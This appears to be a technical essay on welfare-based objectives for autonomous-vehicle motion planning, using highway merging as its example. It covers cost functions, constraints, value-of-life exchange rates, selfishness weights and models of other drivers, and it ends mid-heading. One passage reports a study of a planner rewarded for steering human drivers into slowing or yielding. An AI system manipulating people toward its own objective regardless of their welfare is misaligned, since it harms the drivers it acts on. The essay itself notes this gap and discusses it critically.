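# Encoding utilitarian welfare objectives in autonomous vehicle planning and the agent models they require

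## The merging problem and the terms needed to plan it

An autonomous vehicle runs several programs. Some turn camera, radar and laser readings into a picture of the road, and others work the steering, throttle and brakes. The planner uses that picture to repeatedly choose the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. It compares paths using an objective, which is a measure of how good each one is. A selfish objective measures only the vehicle's own safety, progress and comfort. A welfare objective adds up the gains and losses of all affected road users and weights everyone equally. To use a welfare objective, a planner must predict how other drivers will respond to the vehicle, because their welfare depends on what they do next, which depends partly on what the vehicle does.

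Highway merging shows this dependence with very few people involved. A car on an on-ramp has to enter a lane of faster traffic before the ramp runs out. In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) treat the on-ramp as a classic two-player problem, in which the merging vehicle has little room or time and often faces a single driver in the main lane whose willingness to yield it can only estimate. Merging also fits well with the definition of interaction adopted by Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, which says that two road users interact when they may soon compete for the same space and each one's behaviour affects the other's.

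A merge is a more ordinary example than the one most people associate with the ethics of self-driving cars, the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the trolley problem misdescribes the technology, because a vehicle makes a long sequence of choices under uncertainty rather than a single choice with known results. For Roff, the moral question lies in the objectives that engineers select. An ordinary merge involves only a few seconds and some braking, but an objective that gives those seconds the wrong weight will repeat the error on every trip.

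Highways have also turned out harder than the industry expected. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports the old assumption that freeways would be easy because they have no jaywalkers and no left turns across traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. The ban followed incidents in construction zones, according to the headline of CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so it isn't evidence for or against merging being difficult.

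### How a planner works

A planner starts from the state: the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the road users around it, together with the map. It generates candidate plans, each a path and a speed profile over a horizon of a few seconds. For each candidate it needs a prediction of where everyone else will be. It then scores the candidates, either by a cost, where lower is better, or by a reward, where higher is better; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. *CoPlanner* (2025) states the classical form of the choice in one line:

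$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} J(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate plan, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of plans the vehicle could drive, $J$ is the cost, and $\tau^*$ is the plan with the lowest cost.

The vehicle executes only the first step of the winning plan, a fraction of a second long, then measures the state again and solves the problem again. Engineers call this model predictive control, or receding-horizon control, since the horizon moves forward with the vehicle. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trace it to the chemical industry of the 1970s, where processes ran slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Robots may now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Replanning at each step lets the vehicle use new measurements. If a driver in the through lane speeds up half a second into a merge, the next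 plan can take account of it and the vehicle can back out.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that replanning by repeated optimisation does not by itself make a robot robust, because the result still depends on the sensors, the quality of the predictions, the available computing time and how much the controls can still change. For example, a car that has reached the end of its ramp has few good plans left, however often it replans.

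*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi et al., 2026) gives a complete example of the loop. The planner randomly perturbs the controls in its previous plan to produce many candidates. For each candidate, a learned model generates several predictions of how surrounding drivers might respond. Similar candidates share one set of predictions to save computation. The planner calculates the candidate's cost under each prediction and averages these costs, giving likelier predictions more weight. It then blends the candidates into one plan, giving far more weight to those with lower costs, applies the plan's first control, and starts the next round from the rest.

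The averaging step can be written as

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid \tau)\, c(\tau, b)$$

where $b$ is one version of the others' behaviour, $c(\tau, b)$ is the cost if the vehicle drives $\tau$ and the others do $b$, and $P(b \mid \tau)$ is the probability of $b$ given that the vehicle drives $\tau$. Most of the difficulty in this subject sits in that last term. A planner with a fixed forecast replaces it with $P(b)$, a prediction that stays the same whatever the vehicle does. An agent model that keeps the $\tau$ can represent influence, meaning the change in another driver's behaviour that the vehicle's own action causes.

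### Cost, constraint and penalty

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple cost for keeping to a path:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \lvert \delta(j+1) - \delta(j) \rvert$$

The first sum adds up the squared distance $e$ between the vehicle's path and the desired one at $N$ moments. The second adds up the changes in the steering angle $\delta$. A higher $C_2$ makes the car steer more gently but stray further from the path. The weights may reflect how much each term actually matters, or the designer may just have tuned them until the ride felt right. The difference hardly matters for steering, but once the terms include other people's delay, the weights also determine how much each person's time counts.

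A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever the vehicle could gain by breaking it. Qi and colleagues write the safety distance this way:

$$\lVert p^{e}_t - p^{o}_t \rVert - d_{\text{safe}} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

The symbols $p^e_t$ and $p^o_t$ stand for the positions of the vehicle and the other car at time $t$. If $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 10 metres, the planner rejects a plan that leaves 9.9 metres between them, even if it would save everybody a minute.

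A penalty turns the same condition into a charge:

$$J'(\tau) = J(\tau) + w \max\bigl(0,\; d_{\text{safe}} - d(\tau)\bigr)$$

where $d(\tau)$ is the smallest gap the plan leaves and $w$ the price per missing metre. How this behaves depends on $w$. Suppose that each metre shaved off the gap saves the vehicle 1.5 seconds. At a price of 1 second per metre the planner shaves, since every metre still earns it half a second. At a price of 2 it keeps the full 10 metres whenever some plan allows it, and gives ground only when none does. *ElastiQP* (2026), which presents a solver for robot control, draws this distinction in general terms: an ordinary soft constraint trades the condition against the objective every time the robot plans, whereas a penalty with a high enough price leaves the answer unchanged until the conditions conflict. The word "penalty" normally means the first kind, a charge that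 other terms can outweigh. The second kind is closer to a constraint with an emergency exit.

### Why a merge tests utilitarianism

Utilitarianism ranks acts by the total welfare they bring about, which is the good they do to everyone minus the bad. A benefit to one person counts as much as the same benefit to another, so the vehicle's passenger has no priority over a stranger in the next lane. Nobody can know in advance how a merge will turn out, so the version a planner can use ranks acts by expected welfare. It multiplies the welfare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results.

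The last step departs slightly from classic utilitarianism, because a planner can only use likely consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians held that whether an act is right depends on its actual consequences rather than its foreseeable or likely ones.

The likely consequences of a merge depend on another driver's choice. The same manoeuvre, from the same position and at the same speed, is beneficial if the driver behind eases off but a nuisance if that driver closes the gap. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates two cases that differ in this way. In the first, the merging vehicle accelerates after about two seconds, and half a second later the aggressive driver behind also accelerates and refuses the merge. The vehicle revises its estimate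 of that driver and merges ahead of a more cautious one further back. In the second, the driver in the same position is cautious, and the vehicle merges ahead straight away.

The merging vehicle can influence the other driver's choice. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) reports human data from a simplified merging task. A vehicle was more likely to go first the larger its projected lead and, for a given lead, less likely to go first if it was the faster of the two. By adjusting its speed, the merging vehicle can change both its projected lead and its relative speed before the two cars meet.

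Misjudging the other driver's willingness to yield in either direction can make a merge slower or less safe. In on-ramp simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, a planner with a fixed forecast took 11.5 seconds on average to merge and still collided in 10% of runs. Three simplified planners that partly accounted for the vehicle's own plan collided in 15 to 25% of runs, which the researchers attributed to overestimating how much the other driver would yield. The full planner averaged 8.3 seconds and had no collisions. Each planner had only 20 runs, so a 10% collision rate is two crashes, and the exact ranking is uncertain.

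### Two worked cases

Two invented cases, one on each side of the merge, make the differences between the designs concrete. Both use the person-second, which is one second of delay to one person. Other losses, such as hard braking or a fright, are converted into this unit. The figures are illustrative, not measured. Each car carries one person, and each figure is a gain or loss compared with the option that changes nothing.

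In the ramp case, the vehicle is on the on-ramp while driver H approaches in the through lane, followed by driver F. The vehicle can wait for both to pass or merge ahead of H. The probability that H yields is $p$, which a later step in the design predicts.

| Ramp case | Vehicle | H | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle waits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle moves in, H yields | +6 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
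| Vehicle moves in, H does not yield, vehicle aborts | −8 | −3 | −1 | −12 |

Even when the merge succeeds, two people lose and one gains. A utilitarian still counts the result as positive because the one gain is larger than the two losses combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleading because the sizes of the gains and losses matter as well as the number of people on each side.

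The expected total from moving in is $3p - 12(1-p)$, or $15p - 12$, so moving in is better than waiting only if $p$ is above 0.8. A selfish planner counts only the first column, which gives $14p - 8$, and moves in if $p$ is above about 0.57. When $p$ is 0.7, the vehicle's passenger gains an average of 1.8 person-seconds by moving in, but the three people together lose 1.5. The table assumes that the vehicle always aborts in time to avoid a collision. A real planner would also have to account for the small chance that it does not.

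In the gap case, the vehicle is already in the through lane with F behind it, and a human driver is coming down the ramp. The vehicle can keep its speed or slow to let the ramp driver in.

| Gap case | Vehicle | F | Ramp driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle keeps its speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle slows | −2 | −1 | +6 | +3 |

The sums match those of the successful merge, with the vehicle now in H's place. The case assumes that the ramp driver takes the gap, so there is no $p$ to estimate and the decision depends only on the objective. A selfish planner never slows, because its passenger would lose two seconds and gain nothing.

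Tables of this kind are common in research on merging, but many list only one party's rewards. Lin and Tian's example gives vehicle A 2 or 5 points for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on whether vehicle B merges early or late. These rewards are enough to predict that A will yield, since yielding scores higher in both cases. To identify the best outcome, a welfare planner also needs B's rewards and those of anyone behind who has no move to make but loses time.

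### Three designs

A welfare-sum design chooses the plan with the highest expected total, so on the ramp it moves in when $p$ exceeds 0.8, and in the gap case it slows. A constraint-based design discards every plan that breaks a fixed condition, such as a minimum distance or a limit on how hard H would have to brake, then chooses the remaining plan that scores best on the vehicle's own objective. A penalty-based design keeps the vehicle's own objective but subtracts a penalty for harm to others, so a large enough gain to the vehicle can outweigh the penalty. Gerdes and Thornton compare minimising a cost function to judging acts by their consequences, and imposing constraints to following moral rules.

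Designers choose the objective separately from the agent model, so one can be sophisticated when the other is not. The planner of Mustafa and colleagues predicts how each nearby driver will react to each candidate plan. Its cost function includes path tracking, speed and the risk of collision, but not the time H and F lose if H brakes hard to let the vehicle in and F brakes behind H.

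## Writing the welfare function: whose interests count, in what units and with what weights

To count the time that H and F lose, the designer has to write a welfare function, a formula that turns each possible outcome into one number for everybody affected. In the notation already introduced, the expected welfare of a plan is

$$W(\tau) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid \tau) \sum_{i} u_i(\tau, b)$$

where $i$ runs over the people affected and $u_i$ is the gain or loss to person $i$. The agent model supplies the probabilities. The designer decides who is on the list, what goes into $u_i$ and what unit it is in. No weight stands in front of $u_i$, so everyone counts equally unless the designer adds one.

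### Who is on the list

The ramp case and the gap case count no one behind driver F, but in real traffic there are usually more cars. In the gap case, slowing down gains 3 person-seconds overall. If four more cars follow F and each of their drivers loses one second, the total drops to −1 and the vehicle should keep its speed. A designer who counts only as far back as the last car the sensors can detect gives everyone behind it a weight of zero.

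Transport economists already count delay to people in other vehicles. US Department of Transportation (2024) guidance on benefit-cost analysis for federal grant applicants treats this delay as an external cost, which drivers impose on others and are unlikely to consider when they decide where and when to travel. A selfish planner in an autonomous vehicle also leaves this cost out.

The designer must also choose whether to count vehicles or people. Utilitarianism counts people, but a planner can rarely detect how many are in the next car, so it needs an average. The Department's figure is 1.52 people per passenger vehicle across all travel, with 1.34 at weekday peaks and 1.81 at weekends. Suppose the merging vehicle carries one person and the designer assumes 1.52 in each of the other two cars. The losses of H and F then count for about 50% more, and the minimum probability of yielding that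 justifies the merge rises from 0.8 to about 0.91. An empty robotaxi has no passenger whose time it could save, so in the ramp case it should always wait unless a customer is waiting for it elsewhere.

Pedestrians are rare on highways, but a planner that also drives in towns needs to count their interests. The Department values time spent walking or waiting at 38.80 dollars an hour, twice its rate for personal travel in a car. This is compatible with weighting everyone's welfare equally if a second spent standing at the kerb is twice as unpleasant as one spent in a car. In the same guidance, each mile per hour by which traffic slows is worth 10 cents per mile to people walking beside it, on roads of up to 45 miles per hour. At the assumed walking speed of 3.2 miles per hour, slowing traffic by one mile per hour during a minute's walk is worth about one second of car travel time.

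Total and average welfare rank plans the same way as long as every plan is evaluated over the same people. The rankings can differ if the designer averages only over the people each plan affects. Delaying one person by 4 seconds then looks worse than delaying ten people by 3 seconds each, although the second plan causes 30 person-seconds of delay and the first only 4. Philosophers debate total versus average welfare mainly for choices that change how many people will exist, which a merge does not normally do.

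### What goes into each person's loss

A merge can cost someone time, comfort, peace of mind or health. One way to write this is

$$u_i = -\Bigl(d_i + k\,h_i + f_i + \sum_{s} q_{is} V_s\Bigr)$$

where $d_i$ is the delay in seconds, $h_i$ measures how hard person $i$ has to brake, $k$ converts braking into seconds, $f_i$ is the cost of a fright, $q_{is}$ is the probability of an injury of severity $s$, and $V_s$ is the cost of that injury. A gain in time makes $d_i$ negative.

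Delay is the easiest term to measure. To measure discomfort from braking, the designer needs a threshold at which it begins. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles offer one possible reference. Where no specific traffic rule applies, vehicles carrying standing or unrestrained occupants must normally keep their combined horizontal acceleration below 2.4 metres per second squared and its rate of change below 5 metres per second cubed. Those limits protect the vehicle's own occupants, but a welfare function would apply the same scale to H, who also feels the effects of braking.

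Fright is harder to account for because it may be a loss even when the risk is small, as when a driver is badly scared by a merge that was never likely to cause a crash. But the amount people will pay to avoid a risk may already include their dread of it, so a designer who prices risk from such payments and then adds a term for fright may count part of the same loss twice.

Many published planners use a much shorter list. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues, 2018) studies two cars that must swap lanes before the road ends. Each car earns up to 1 point for every one-second step it spends in its target lane, and a collision scores −10, so a collision counts the same as ten seconds in the wrong lane. This does no harm in their set-up, because the planner treats its prediction as certain and looks only six seconds ahead, and no plan can earn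 enough in that time to make up for a crash. But the same numbers would be dangerous in a planner that weights outcomes by their probability, since it would accept a 5% chance of a collision to spend one less second in the wrong lane.

### One unit for time and risk

Official values of time and life give a better exchange rate. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay 137 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 13.7 million dollars to prevent one expected death.

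That is the figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), which also values an hour of one person's travel time at 21.80 dollars. Both are in 2024 dollars, so one can be divided by the other:

$$\frac{13{,}700{,}000 \text{ dollars}}{21.80 \text{ dollars per hour}} \approx 628{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 2.26 \text{ billion seconds}$$

One death therefore counts as much as 2.26 billion person-seconds of delay, or about 72 person-years. An added one-in-a-billion risk of death counts as much as about 2.3 person-seconds of delay.

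The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives a newer value of life of 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. Dividing it by the 21.80 dollars for an hour of travel would mix base years, because that figure is for 2024. The ratio can also change between editions. In 2023 dollars, the Department valued a life at 13.2 million and an hour of personal travel at 19.40, which makes a life worth 2.45 billion seconds. A planner that took its rate from these tables would have cut the weight of a life relative to time by about 8% when the 2024 values replaced them, because the value of time rose faster than the value of a life.

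The 2023 tables also cover injuries. Dividing each value by 19.40 dollars an hour gives the following weights.

| Outcome for one person in a crash | Value in 2023 dollars | Person-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 5,300 | 1 million |
| Possible injury | 118,000 | 22 million |
| Injury that does not incapacitate | 246,900 | 46 million |
| Incapacitating injury | 1,254,700 | 233 million |
| Death | 13,200,000 | 2.45 billion |

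Minor injuries can matter as much as deaths in this calculation because they are much more likely. A one-in-ten-million chance of a possible injury counts as 2.2 person-seconds, nearly as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

Risks of this size can decide a merge. The ramp case left out collisions altogether. Suppose that moving in adds a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody dies, whether or not H yields. The expected total falls from $15p - 12$ to about $15p - 14.3$, and the vehicle should now move in only if $p$ is above 0.95. If the added risk is more than about 1.3 in a billion, the vehicle should wait even when H is certain to yield. An error in the risk estimate that looks negligible can therefore outweigh every figure for delay in the table. (Waiting has risks too, especially near the end of a ramp, and what matters is the difference between the two.)

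A designer also has to decide whether to use one rate for everybody. The 2023 tables value an hour of a truck driver's time at $35.70, an hour of business travel at $33.50 and an hour of personal travel at $19.40. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets these values as percentages of hourly income. A planner that copied them would brake more readily for a truck driver than for someone driving to see a friend. In a welfare objective, income-based rates confuse money with welfare, because a dollar usually matters less to someone who has more of them, though such rates may be sensible for a government deciding whether a road will pay for itself. A single rate per second is cruder but closer to counting everyone equally.

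### Weights between oneself and others

Some planners put the choice between selfishness and concern for others into a single number. Bansal and colleagues combine the reward of the vehicle, $R_R$, and that of the human driver, $R_H$, like this:

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

The weight $\alpha$ is called the selfishness factor. The joint reward counts only the vehicle's own reward at $\alpha = 1$ and only the other driver's at $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is half of $R_R + R_H$, and the planner ranks plans exactly as an equally weighted sum would, because halving every plan's score doesn't change their order.

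Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation (SVO). It is an angle $\varphi$ that describes how much weight a person gives to another's reward relative to their own:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the person's own reward, $r_2$ is the other's, and $g_1$ is what the person tries to maximise. An egoist has an angle of 0° and a pure altruist has an angle of 90°. At 45°, which Schwarting and colleagues call prosocial, the sine and cosine are both about 0.71, so $g_1$ is about $0.71(r_1 + r_2)$, which again gives the same ranking as the plain sum. Between 0° and 90° the two formulas are interchangeable, with $\tan\varphi = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The angle can also be negative, which no $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 can express. A competitive driver at −45° will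 give up some of their own reward to come out ahead of the other.

The ramp case shows what the number does. The passenger's expected gain from moving in was $14p - 8$. The expected change for H and F together is $-3p - 4(1-p)$, or $p - 4$, which is a loss whatever $p$ is. Weighting the first by $\alpha$ and the second by $1-\alpha$, the vehicle moves in if

$$p > \frac{4 + 4\alpha}{1 + 13\alpha}$$

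| $\alpha$ | SVO angle | Vehicle moves in if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (selfish) | 0° | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 14° | 0.63 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 45° | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 56° | 0.90 |
| 1/3 or less | 63° or more | never |

The bottom row shows that more concern for others can lower total welfare. When H is certain to yield, merging leaves the three people 3 person-seconds better off in total, but a vehicle that gives the others twice the weight of its own passenger does not merge. In the gap case, much less than equal concern is enough for the vehicle to slow for the ramp driver, which it does whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.71.

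Both formulas are written for two parties, so a designer who includes more must choose how to combine the other people's rewards. In the ramp calculation, $R_H$ was the sum of H's and F's rewards. If the designer uses their average instead and leaves $\alpha$ at 0.5, the passenger gets as much weight as H and F combined, and the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.69. To weight everyone equally when averaging over $n$ other people, the designer must set $\alpha = 1/(n+1)$.

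### Why a learned reward is not yet welfare

Bansal and colleagues assume that the human driver's reward in these formulas has the same form as the vehicle's. Schwarting and colleagues learn rewards from recorded human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person seems to pursue from how they behave. Learned rewards are useful for predicting what a driver will do, but there are two reasons not to put them straight into the welfare sum.

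People do not always pursue what is good for them. A reward learned from a driver who habitually follows too closely will favour short gaps, which do that driver no good. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue more broadly that a system based only on inverse reinforcement learning cannot arrive at genuine ethical principles, because what people do does not settle what anyone ought to do. One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. If it had been trained on a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. They also distinguish the "utility" that represents a person's preferences from the utility of classical utilitarians, which is something good in itself, such as happiness. The first is at best a rough indicator of the second.

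The same objection applies to the official values of time and life, which are also based on what people choose or say they would pay. But those values at least share a unit.

The second reason is that learned rewards have no fixed scale. If a reward $r$ explains a driver's choices, then $10r$ explains them equally well, because multiplying every option's reward by ten doesn't change which option is best. Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that a driver picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently the driver picks the better option. Doubling $r$ and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions, so the data can't determine $r$ and $\beta$ separately. If the designer fixes $\beta$ at the same value for everyone, the rewards learned for an erratic driver will be small, as if that driver had little at stake.

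The scale of a driver's reward function does not affect predictions of the driver's behaviour, but it can reverse a welfare judgement. In the ramp case, multiplying H's reward by four does not change what H does, but it lowers the total for a successful merge from +3 to −3. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both drivers the same reward function. They note that a learned model could replace the human's reward function, but the designer would first have to find a common scale for the two.

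Welfare is the sum of the $r$ terms in the SVO formula. Summing the $g$ terms instead would give the wrong answer. Suppose H is prosocial and the vehicle's passenger is an egoist. H's $g$ already includes 0.71 of the passenger's reward, so adding the two $g$ terms gives the passenger a weight of 1.71 and H a weight of 0.71. H then counts for less than half as much as the passenger because H is considerate.

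Driving data can't determine how one person's loss of welfare compares with another's. Measuring delay in person-seconds settles the comparison by assuming that a second of delay is about equally bad for everyone. This is often false in particular cases, since one driver may be late for surgery while another has time to spare. It is defensible as a default because the planner can't tell these drivers apart.

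### Many small gains against one grave risk

Once time and death share a unit, enough saved seconds will outweigh a death. For example, the welfare planner will choose a merge that H is certain to accept if it saves a net 3 person-seconds and adds a one-in-a-billion risk of death. A billion such merges save 3 billion person-seconds, and one person is expected to die, which the planner counts as a loss of 2.26 billion person-seconds. Many philosophers object that losing a few seconds gives nobody a complaint close to that of the person who dies, and that complaints should be compared one at a time, never added together.

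A utilitarian can answer that people make this trade whenever they drive somewhere they could have walked. A rule that no amount of time may outweigh any risk of death would stop all traffic. Drivers also change places. Someone who takes the roles of merging passenger, H and F equally often gains an average of 1 second per merge and bears a third of the risk, which is equivalent to a loss of about three quarters of a second at the official rate. By that measure, the policy makes each of them better off in expectation, including the one who will turn out to be unlucky, because nobody knows in advance who that is.

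This reply works well for highways, where the people at risk are mostly the people who save time, but it is weaker where the two groups differ. In an example from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, a vehicle passes closer to a cyclist, which raises both the chance of a collision and the harm it would do to the cyclist. The cyclist gets nothing in return. A utilitarian will still say that total welfare decides, and is right that the saved time has some value, but can no longer say that everyone would have agreed to the trade-off. Some designers add terms for equality or for the worst-off person, which belong with the penalty-based designs.

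A different objection is that harm is not the only thing that matters. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. The vehicle can either brake, in which case the pedestrians die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If avoiding harm is all that counts, the vehicle must kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, since there seems to be a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. A designer can reflect this difference and still maximise an expected value, by scoring outcomes in which a person is killed differently from those in which a person is allowed to die. But that value is no longer a sum of welfare, because the victim loses the same amount either way. The example also supports Keeling's broader claim, against critics of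 trolley cases, that a designer has to decide what utility is before calculating its expected value.

### Legal limits on personal weights

European law removes some of these choices from the designer. Under the 2022 EU rules, the driving system must not weight people by their personal characteristics when every available option puts human life at risk. It also must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. bidt reports a similar ban on decisions based on personal characteristics in Germany's road traffic act and its 2017 ethics code for automated driving.

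An equally weighted sum with one value of life for everybody fits these rules well, unlike an objective that protected the passenger however much it harmed others. Some utilitarians would want the planner to measure the welfare lost in each death. It would then give a twenty-year-old more weight than an eighty-year-old, who usually has fewer years left to lose, but the law forbids this in such a dilemma.

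American regulators recently had the same argument about product safety. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted guidance that valued children's lives twice as much as adults' lives. In February 2026 it withdrew the guidance and went back to a single value for all ages, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the doubling. The decision does not bind vehicle makers, but it removes an official precedent for weighting lives by age.

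The ban on personal weights covers dilemmas about human life, but not how the vehicle shares out seconds of delay. Another clause in the EU rules requires the system to adapt to safety risks and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Read strictly, this would rule out any exchange rate between time and risk, including the 2.3 seconds calculated above. But any moving vehicle accepts some risk to get somewhere, so the clause is easier to apply as a requirement to weight risk to life very heavily against time than as a ban on trading one for the other.

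Under the rules, the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable each road user is. A welfare function can do this without special weights. A cyclist is more likely than a car's occupant to be badly hurt in the same collision, so the cyclist's $q_{is}$ is higher and the expected loss is larger. An old pedestrian is also more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, but it is less clear whether a planner may use that fact. Age would enter the sum as part of a prediction about injury, but the planner would still treat two pedestrians differently because of their ages.

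## Predicting how one driver responds to the vehicle

A welfare planner needs to predict what each other driver will do under each candidate plan and how that will affect the driver's welfare. A selfish planner needs less information. Suppose two forecasts put H the same distance behind the vehicle after three seconds, but H coasts back in one and brakes hard in the other. Both are equally good for the passenger, but total welfare is lower when H brakes hard, because H is less comfortable and F may have to brake too. The agent model therefore has to predict speeds and braking as well as positions, and it has to include drivers who never come near the vehicle.

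### Fixed forecasts and the freezing robot

The simplest forecast assumes that every other car will keep its present speed. This works well over very short times. In the simulations in *Driving is a Game* (2025), constant-speed forecasts of cars' positions a tenth of a second ahead were more accurate than a learned model's. But a merge takes several seconds, and a constant-speed forecast leaves out how a driver might react to the vehicle in that time.

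Suppose the merging vehicle is 5 metres long and must keep 10 metres from both the car in front and the car behind, so it needs a gap of 25 metres. If the cars in the through lane leave 20 metres between them, the forecast contains no usable gap. This amounts to setting $p$ to zero in the ramp case. The vehicle waits for H, then for F, then for everyone behind F, and may come to a stop at the end of the ramp. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* that a planner which ignores other drivers' yielding may never merge into dense traffic.

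Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a workable path usually exists. Trautman and Krause (2010), who studied the problem in crowds of pedestrians in *Unfreezing the robot*, argue that uncertainty about what people will do has little to do with it, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. Uncertainty is a common explanation, and earlier researchers had tried to make the forecasts sharper. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) likewise explains freezing in cars by saying that if the planner is very unsure what everyone nearby will do, the only perfectly safe action is to do nothing. The highway example supports Trautman and Krause, because even a perfect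 forecast of how traffic would flow if the vehicle stayed on the ramp has gaps of only 20 metres.

Ignoring cooperation does not even make a robot reliably cautious. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs among real pedestrians, in which a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. In the merging simulations of Mustafa and colleagues, the planner with a fixed forecast caused the on-ramp collisions already described and also completed only 37.5% of merges from an adjacent lane, against 75% for the full planner. (They report 20 runs per planner, but these percentages fit 16.) *Deep Structured Reactive Planning* (2021) found that, in simulated merges and turns, a planner whose predictions depended on its own plan completed the manoeuvres more effectively than a version whose predictions did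 not, and was no less safe.

Some of the waiting also comes from not planning a separate response to each thing the other cars might do. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) tests a merge into a tight line of cars moving at 10 metres per second, each scripted either to brake or to hold its speed. The proposed planner merged before the fourth car passed in 88% of cases, compared with 30% for a baseline planner. The vehicle could not influence the scripted cars, so the improvement came from planning these separate responses. Both planners had some collisions, partly because the script sometimes made one car brake while the car right behind it did not.

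### Drivers who respond as well as they can

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) replaced the fixed forecast with a best response, the action that is best for a driver given what the vehicle does. They first had to learn the reward that defines "best" for a driver, a weighted sum of features such as speed, heading, distance from the middle of the lane and distance from other cars. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the full method, which records one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

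With that reward in hand, the planner solves one optimisation inside another:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} R_V\bigl(\tau, h^*(\tau)\bigr), \qquad h^*(\tau) = \arg\max_{h} r_H(\tau, h)$$

Here $h$ is what H does, $r_H$ is H's learned reward and $R_V$ is the vehicle's objective. For each candidate plan $\tau$, the inner problem finds H's best response $h^*(\tau)$. The outer problem picks the plan that scores best once H has responded.

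The formula treats H as able to see the vehicle's whole plan. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that the plan covers only a short time, so H can extrapolate it from how the vehicle is already moving. H also takes the plan as given. Letting H and the vehicle influence each other would turn the problem into a full game, which Sadigh considers too slow to solve and a poor description of how people drive.

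The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. On a poster about the same work, Sadigh and colleagues compare two planners changing lanes. The one that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the one that models the human's response merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake.

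Ten licensed drivers then tried three of these situations in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. In the control condition, the automated car's objective covered only speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, it also rewarded the car for getting the human to slow down, move further left or right, or cross the intersection first, depending on the situation. All three effects appeared, and if the added reward had made no difference, results at least this strong would arise in fewer than one in 10,000 repeats of the study. But drivers did not react exactly as the model predicted, and a test of ten people in a simple simulator can't show how large the effects would be on a road.

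The study measured whether the car could influence how people drove, not whether they were better off. In the first situation, the car earned reward by slowing the human driver. A welfare objective can use the same response model but would penalize the plan for that loss of speed.

### The gradient of the welfare sum

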